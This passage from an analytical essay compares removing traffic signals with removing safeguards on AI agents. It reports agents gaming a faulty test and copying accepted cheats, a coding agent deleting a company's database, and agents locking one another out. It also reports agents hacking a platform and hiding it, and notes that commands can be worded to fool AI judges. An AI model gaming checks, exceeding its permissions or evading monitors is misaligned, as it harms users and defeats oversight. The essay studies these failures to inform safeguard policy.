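No attacker adapted to the safeguards, but someone who knows the rules can write a command that matches none of them and word it to fool the judge too. Yang's statistical tests also detected no overlap between the rules and the judges, which does not establish that the two are independent.

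Yang requested one version of Opus as the judge, but the records show that the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches with another. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the switch was a field in the record of each call. A company that rents an AI judge may therefore not know which one is checking its agents, whereas a fixed rule stays the same until someone edits it.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

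Yang's judges looked at actions without knowing what other agents had done. Agents in a team often read one another's work, which can change how they behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this effect in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents.

Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit a test and required an agent that couldn't finish to stop and explain why. An honest agent submitted correct code or reported the bad test, while a cheating agent made its code return the wrong answer to pass.

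Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code, and an automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Vaid also planted cheats in the record, which gives stronger evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of the main model's agents cheated, compared with 44% with none. The share also rose for two other OpenAI models, from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for the newer gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the bad test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so not all models have this weakness.

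In another experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. On another, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

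### Why rejecting a cheat did little

Vaid then had an AI reviewer read each submission, and it approved only one of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) went on to cheat. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced cheating only from 96% to 68%.

A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the record had no labels, and 82% cheated when it labelled the cheat as accepted.

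The fixed test was wrong and accepted the cheats, while the AI reviewer, which ran on the same model as the cheating agents, caught nearly all of them, so these results don't support preferring fixed rules to AI judges. Agents can also aim to satisfy a published rule instead of doing the task. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, which makes the check harder to game but somewhat less legible.

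The results are evidence against having agents read one another's work and then decide together. Majority voting reduces violations if each agent usually follows the rule, but increases them if each usually breaks it. Suppose three agents vote on whether to follow a rule. If each independently breaks it 7% of the time, the majority breaks it 1.4% of the time. If all three have seen a violation accepted and each breaks the rule 94% of the time, the majority breaks it 99% of the time.

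This example assumes that agents vote as they act, but an agent with a separate job can do better, as Vaid's reviewer did. No one has tested whether a reviewer would stay strict after reading a long record of accepted cheats. Until someone does, it would be safer to keep the reviewer from seeing the team's record and to keep rejected work out of that record.

### When copies of one model supervise each other

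A group of honest agents can also reach a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong choice, while facts that only one of them knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and those running on the other models between 17% and 36%. Agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way once the others agreed.

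In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an AI agent ran a small shop in the company's office, and Anthropic added a second agent, running on the same model, to supervise it as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled. The executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that US law forbids it.

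Making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them was among the most effective changes. This was one shop running on 2025 models, so it gives an example of shared blind spots but does not measure them.

Newer models negotiate much better. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of a model shared a computer, and each had orders to rewrite the same program in a different language. In most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, one agent locked the others out or the agents never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent first locked the others out. A fixed limit on which agent could change the computer's accounts would have prevented the lockouts.

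### A database deleted in nine seconds

In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, the founder of PocketOS blamed both the agent and Railway, the cloud company that stored the data.

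Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the command, which was a single request to delete a storage volume, sent with an access token. The token established that the sender had permission, but not that the request was sensible.

Railway already had a safeguard that would have prevented most of the damage. When a customer deleted data through its website, the company kept the data for 48 hours in case the customer wanted it back. But when a program requested a deletion, Railway carried it out at once, "with no way to undo it", in the company's words, quoted by Tom's Hardware. Railway recovered the data and now applies the 48-hour delay to every deletion.

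That delay is external to the agent and works regardless of the agent's model or reasons, whether the cause is a mistake, a hijacked agent or a careless employee. Customers can understand it in one sentence. An AI judge might also have blocked the command, but the delay would have protected the data even if the judge had approved it.

### Where the comparison with junctions breaks down

Measurements on software and evidence from roads both show that layers that work differently protect better than several of the same kind, and that human checks fail when too many requests arrive, as Waymo's did in San Francisco. But software agents differ from cars in ways that affect which safeguards suit them.

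Agents have open-ended tasks, and whether an action is dangerous can depend on what the user wanted. In one case Anthropic reports, an employee asked an agent for read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to grant full control of the company's cloud account. An AI judge blocked the action because it didn't match the request. An AI judge is useful here because a fixed rule could forbid that level of access to everyone but couldn't check whether the user had asked for it.

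Many agents are also copies of one model, and they tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate work the same name. In another, agents competing for a shared queue sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Cars may run identical software too, but VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' protocol has a fixed rule that breaks ties by vehicle number. Identical agents need a rule like that even more, because they can't rely on differences in their thinking to break ties.

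Finally, people can undo some of an agent's actions, whereas nobody can reverse a collision, so a junction's safeguards have to act before one happens. A company can restore a deleted file if it has kept a copy, which is why Railway's delay imposes little burden and a mistaken edit does little harm. Pausing an agent is also usually safe, while a car that stops inside a junction may get hit. A leaked password or customer list is more like a collision, because nobody can make the recipients forget it. Limits on such actions have to work before the agent acts, and the miss rates of today's AI judges are too high for them to be the only limit.

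## Who may remove a safeguard, and on what conditions

Most people who have considered removing traffic signals take one of three positions. Some would remove them once most vehicles are automated. Others would first require an independent replacement. A third group would keep something visible at the junction no matter how well the cars coordinate.

### When should a city remove its lights?

Dresner and Stone argue that traffic lights will stop making sense once most vehicles drive themselves. They picture an automated car waiting at a red light in the middle of the night, with no other vehicle for blocks.

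Their best argument is that small delays add up quickly. If 20,000 vehicles a day cross a junction and each saves five seconds, they save about 10,000 hours a year, worth about $200,000 at $20 an hour. US transport officials value preventing a death at about $13 million, so by this reckoning the savings from removal outweigh the harm unless it causes more than one extra death at the junction every 65 years.

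By the same calculation, a city with 1,000 such junctions could accept about 15 extra deaths a year to save time. The calculation also counts the whole five seconds as a benefit of removing the lights, although a city could save some of that time by coordinating cars and keeping the lights. If removal itself saved only one second, the acceptable number would fall to three, and nobody has measured how much of the saving comes from removal. "Most vehicles" isn't a natural threshold either, because the remaining drivers and all pedestrians still need to know when to go.

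Railway engineers in effect took the second position when they removed lineside signals but kept the interlocking. The argument for this position is that a safeguard protects people through what it does, whatever it looks like. R2IM's cameras, for example, can detect a car that a red light would not stop. But testing can't confirm that two layers are independent at very low failure rates. People on foot also can't tell when a hidden layer has failed, as happened at the Cambrian level crossings.

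Leila Hajibabai, one of the engineers behind the white traffic light, wants to keep a signal for pedestrians and cyclists. According to FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, visible devices can be meant for driving automation systems as well as vulnerable road users. The argument for always keeping a visible signal is that anyone can read it and notice when it breaks.

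On an ordinary street, a city needs both an independent check and a visible display, because neither can replace the other. The display need not be a traffic light, as Philadelphia's stop signs showed. A fenced container terminal with no people on foot doesn't need a display, because nobody is there to read it.

### How American cities take out a signal

American engineers already have a procedure for removing signals. FHWA (2023) made the manual the national standard for traffic control devices on all public roads. The current version is the 11th Edition with Revision 1, dated December 2025, according to FHWA's *11th Edition of the MUTCD* (2023), a web page for the version it replaced. Caltrans' *Traffic Control Signals* (2026) gives the procedure in California's edition, which amends the 2023 text. If an engineering study finds that a signal is no longer justified and the city decides to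 remove it, the city should:

1. Decide what will control the traffic afterwards.
2. Clear anything that blocks drivers' view.
3. Tell the public about the removal study.
4. Flash or cover the signal heads for at least 90 days, and put up stop signs or other devices.
5. Remove the signal if the data from the trial confirm that nobody needs it.

The city may leave the poles, cabinet and cables in place while it continues to study the junction. TxDOT's *Removal of Traffic Signals* gives the same steps for Texas.

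The order is sensible, because the city chooses the replacement before it touches the signal and can still uncover the lights if the trial goes badly. However, the steps are "guidance", which engineers should normally follow but may depart from. California also has a binding rule that nobody may turn off a working signal without arranging temporary control by traffic officers, stop signs or an approved temporary signal. People at the kerb can see all three, so on its plain wording the rule would forbid a city from switching off the lights and relying on radio alone.

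Ninety days is too short to measure safety by counting crashes. Junctions with a poor view averaged 4.85 crashes a year in the 1980 federal study. Even at that rate, about 30% of junctions would have no crashes during a 90-day trial if crashes happen at random. Engineers would also have to count near misses and hard braking. Even then, they would learn little about rare software faults, which could take far longer to appear.

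The manual's open-ended list of alternatives to signals includes roundabouts, stop signs, flashing beacons and turning restrictions, but not coordination between vehicles. FHWA can also approve experiments with new devices. The city must agree to end the experiment if it causes significant safety concerns, and to restore the site within three months after it ends. It is unclear whether a city would need this approval for a manager that communicates only by radio, because such a manager may not count as a traffic control device. The duty to restore the site would be worth applying even if it does not.

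### What counts as independent in industry

The manual has no test for whether a replacement is independent of what it guards against. Industrial safety engineers have one in the electronics safety standard IEC 61508. Its 2010 edition lets designers treat two layers as independent only if the layers:

- are unlikely enough to fail together, given how safe the whole system has to be
- work in different ways
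- use different technologies
- share no parts, services or supplies whose failure could make both fail dangerously
- share no operating, maintenance or test procedures.

If the layers do not meet all these conditions, designers need an analysis showing that they are independent enough. Three of the conditions separate the safeguards described so far:

| Condition | Conflict monitor and signal controller | R2IM's cameras and intersection manager | AI judge and agent on the same model |
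|---|---|---|---|
| Work in different ways | Yes: one runs the sequence, the other measures lamp voltages | Partly: the cameras measure positions, but the manager compares them | No |
| Use different technologies | Largely, because of the diode card | Partly | No |
| Share nothing that could make both fail dangerously | Mostly: a power cut darkens the lamps but can't show two greens | No: the manager also runs the check | No |

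Even the conflict monitor might not meet the condition on procedures, because the same technicians may service both devices and make the same mistake on each.

Under the standard, designers must also assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, unless they build it to the standard's requirements. At that rate, a city with 1,000 junctions would have a dangerous failure about every four days, so it would need another layer.

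IEC 61511, which applies these ideas to refineries and chemical plants, sets a similar limit on protection that runs inside the ordinary control system. Designers may credit such protection with cutting a risk by at most a factor of ten, and it must be separate from whatever started the fault. When Dresner and Stone's manager refused new reservations after a breakdown, the number of crashed cars fell by a factor of 28. An assessor following IEC 61511 would credit this refusal with a factor of ten at most, and would give it no credit against a fault in the manager itself.

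### Who approves a change to a plant

Under IEC 61511, a plant needs a written procedure for authorising changes to its safety equipment. Engineers first analyse how, if at all, the change would affect safety. If it would, they return to the earliest design stage affected and work forward again from there. They must not begin the work until an authorised person has approved it. An assessment team then reviews the change, and the team must include at least one senior, competent person from outside the design team.

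IEC 61508 requires the assessor to be more independent of the designer as the danger grows. It grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4. At level 1 the assessor may be another person in the same department, while at level 4 the assessor must come from a separate organisation. At levels 2 and 3, the choice depends partly on how new and complicated the design is. A target of one dangerous failure in a billion hours is at the strict end of level 4, so a separate organisation would have to assess a signal-free junction built to that target.

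A plant may run with a safety device temporarily bypassed only if an analysis shows that other measures provide enough protection. The Zurich control centre had no adequate substitutes for its disconnected equipment on the night of the Überlingen collision.

These rules leave a gap because the plant's owner usually decides who authorises a change and often pays the assessor, while people living next to the plant have no say. Independent assessment also depends on how carefully the assessor works, as the Cambrian failure showed.

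### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists AI safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, among high-risk uses. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's answers.

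These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the amendment took effect on 27 July, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include safety components for managing road traffic |
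| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate |

One reason for the delay was that the standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that makers are supposed to follow. They published the first in October 2026, but it covers how a company manages quality, so engineers still have no harmonised standard for effective human oversight.

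The Act would probably cover LIDSA, in which a language model assigns right of way. It might not cover Dresner and Stone's first-come-first-served manager, because the Act's definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Yet a fault in either system could cause the same collision. The Act leaves the details for the cars themselves to vehicle-approval law. It would not normally treat a company's buying agent as high-risk.

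Article 14 is also hard to apply to a junction. Nobody can approve each crossing when a car needs an answer within a second, and Dresner and Stone found that a button that stopped every car would be dangerous. An overseer could realistically stop new cars from entering, reduce speeds or return to using the traffic signals. The last option is possible only if the city has kept the signals.

### Microsoft's draft code

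While the Act regulates how companies build AI systems, Microsoft has drafted rules for how its own models should behave. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure. The draft thus ranks human control above finishing a task, so an agent that completed its work by disabling a safeguard would have failed. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, adds that the models may not hide their reasoning.

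Microsoft published the draft code on 14 September and invited comments for six weeks, after which it planned to use the code in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page document is meant to guide models from 2027 onwards. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that the matter was urgent because in July roughly 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and had at times tried to hide what they had done.

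The requirement to communicate understandably would be useful at a junction, where it would presumably rule out the four-number code that Lifshits and colleagues' cars learned to use. The rule against resisting shutdown also helps keep an external safeguard working.

But the code is not an independent layer. Microsoft trains the rules into the model they are supposed to restrain, so a flaw in training could affect both how the agent behaves and whether it follows the rules. Written instructions can also fail outright, as they did in Vaid's experiments on cheating. A company that uses Microsoft's models would still need limits that work when a model doesn't follow its code.

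### A fallback that can no longer carry the traffic

Supporters of removal can offer to keep the old safeguard in reserve, but it may stop working if people come to depend too heavily on the new system.

Suppose a city adds coordination to a junction and keeps the signals as a fallback. The signals can pass 1,800 vehicles an hour. Because delays are short, the junction attracts more traffic, until 3,000 vehicles arrive in the busiest hour. If coordination then fails and the signals take over, the queue grows by

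3,000 − 1,800 = 1,200 vehicles an hour, or 20 a minute.

After an hour, 1,200 vehicles are waiting, and the last will wait 40 minutes. If each vehicle takes up 7.5 metres and they spread evenly over 12 approach lanes, the queue in each lane is 750 metres long. In most cities, queues that long would block neighbouring junctions to all traffic, including ambulances.

The fallback can be lost without anyone deciding to give it up. If traffic in the busiest hour starts at 1,500 vehicles and grows by 5% a year, it passes 1,800 in the fourth year and reaches 3,000 after about 14 years. For about ten years in between, an inspector would find the signals working perfectly, even though they could not handle rush-hour traffic.

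The lights would still keep conflicting cars apart. The danger is that operators have a strong reason to leave a faulty manager running if they know the lights will jam the district.

A city can avoid this by using coordination to shorten waits without increasing traffic. Tachet and colleagues calculated that coordinating cars in groups would remove nearly all the delay at an almost saturated light with no extra cars. If the city limits reservations to 1,800 an hour, drivers keep most of that benefit and the signals remain usable. Extra capacity is much harder to remove once people have chosen homes and jobs that depend on it.

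Critics can fairly object that a cap wastes road space the city has already paid for. A city might allow more traffic if it has a plan for diverting the excess and tests that plan by occasionally running on signals alone during rush hour. A test at 3 am would show that the lamps work, but not that the plan can handle heavy traffic.

A company can lose human approval in the same way. A manager who spends three minutes on each order can check 160 in an eight-hour day. If an AI judge takes over and the buying agent later places 1,000 orders a day, the company would need seven managers to restore human approval. If it has only one manager, the fallback has to include a limit on the number of orders.

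### Who should approve the removal

Agents should not approve the removal of a safeguard that restrains them. A vote among them would add little assurance, because they may all make the same mistake. They can contribute evidence, such as records of near misses or of harmless actions that a rule blocked, and they can propose a better rule. Someone else has to check that evidence, since the agents produced it.

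Companies have a better claim to remove a safeguard, because they know their systems best and can act faster than a regulator. Waymo found that its human check was delaying cars in a power cut and removed it for that situation. Anthropic and OpenAI had good evidence that people approved nearly everything. But the company that gains from speed also chooses what to measure. Waymo's account of the power cut omitted how often remote staff had prevented a mistake, which an outsider would need to know to judge its decision.

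Technical permission does not settle who may remove a safeguard either. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company's own rules can limit what an agent can reach but cannot establish under whose authority it acts. An access token, like the one the coding agent used to delete PocketOS's database, shows that a system accepted the request, but not who is legally responsible or whether that person had the right to allow it. The paper proposes an independent registry that ties each agent to a legal person and allows the agent's authority to be revoked. It leaves testing the idea in practice and dealing with agents outside the registry as open problems.

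Without such arrangements, courts usually decide after the harm has happened. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. A judgment could make companies more careful, but at a junction, someone needs to refuse a bad removal before it happens.

Existing law gives little say to people who bear the risk without using the system. Under the manual, American cities should tell the public about a removal study, but its steps do not require anyone's agreement. Under the AI Act's 2024 text, the maker of a high-risk system for road traffic can certify its own compliance. The text also exempts these systems from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights, and it does not give people affected by them the right to an explanation that it provides for some other high-risk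 systems.

Removing a safeguard can benefit some people and endanger others. The $200,000 a year from shorter delays goes to people in cars, while an extra death may be that of a pedestrian who saved no time. Adding the benefit and the risk together hides this difference. An authority should therefore estimate the risk separately for pedestrians, cyclists, blind people and remaining drivers, and refuse a removal that makes any of these groups less safe.

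Such a rule could block a change that saves ten drivers and kills one pedestrian, which would be a drawback. In practice the city could usually give up some of the gain to protect the people who would be worse off, for example by keeping a walk signal that cars must obey. Giving every resident a veto would be worse, because one objector could preserve a signal that causes crashes.

A public body that answers to both drivers and pedestrians should decide whether to remove the signal, with an assessor whom neither the vendor nor the operator chooses. The body should publish the evidence and reply to objections before the trial starts. Blind people and others who depend on the signal should test the replacement, since a public notice alone won't reveal whether they can use it.

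For software, who should decide whether to remove a safeguard depends on whom it protects. A company may reasonably drop a check that protects only its own money. If the check protects customers' data, as Railway's 48-hour delay did, the company should not be able to remove it alone. Customers could sign contracts that require their consent, and a regulator would have to act for people who have no contract, such as those whose details are in a customer's database.

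Restoring a safeguard should require much less approval than removing one. A technician who suspects a fault should be able to immediately stop new cars from entering and explain afterwards, and an employee should be able to pause a buying agent in the same way. If the suspicion is wrong, people lose some time, but waiting for permission could let a fault cause a collision or a data leak.
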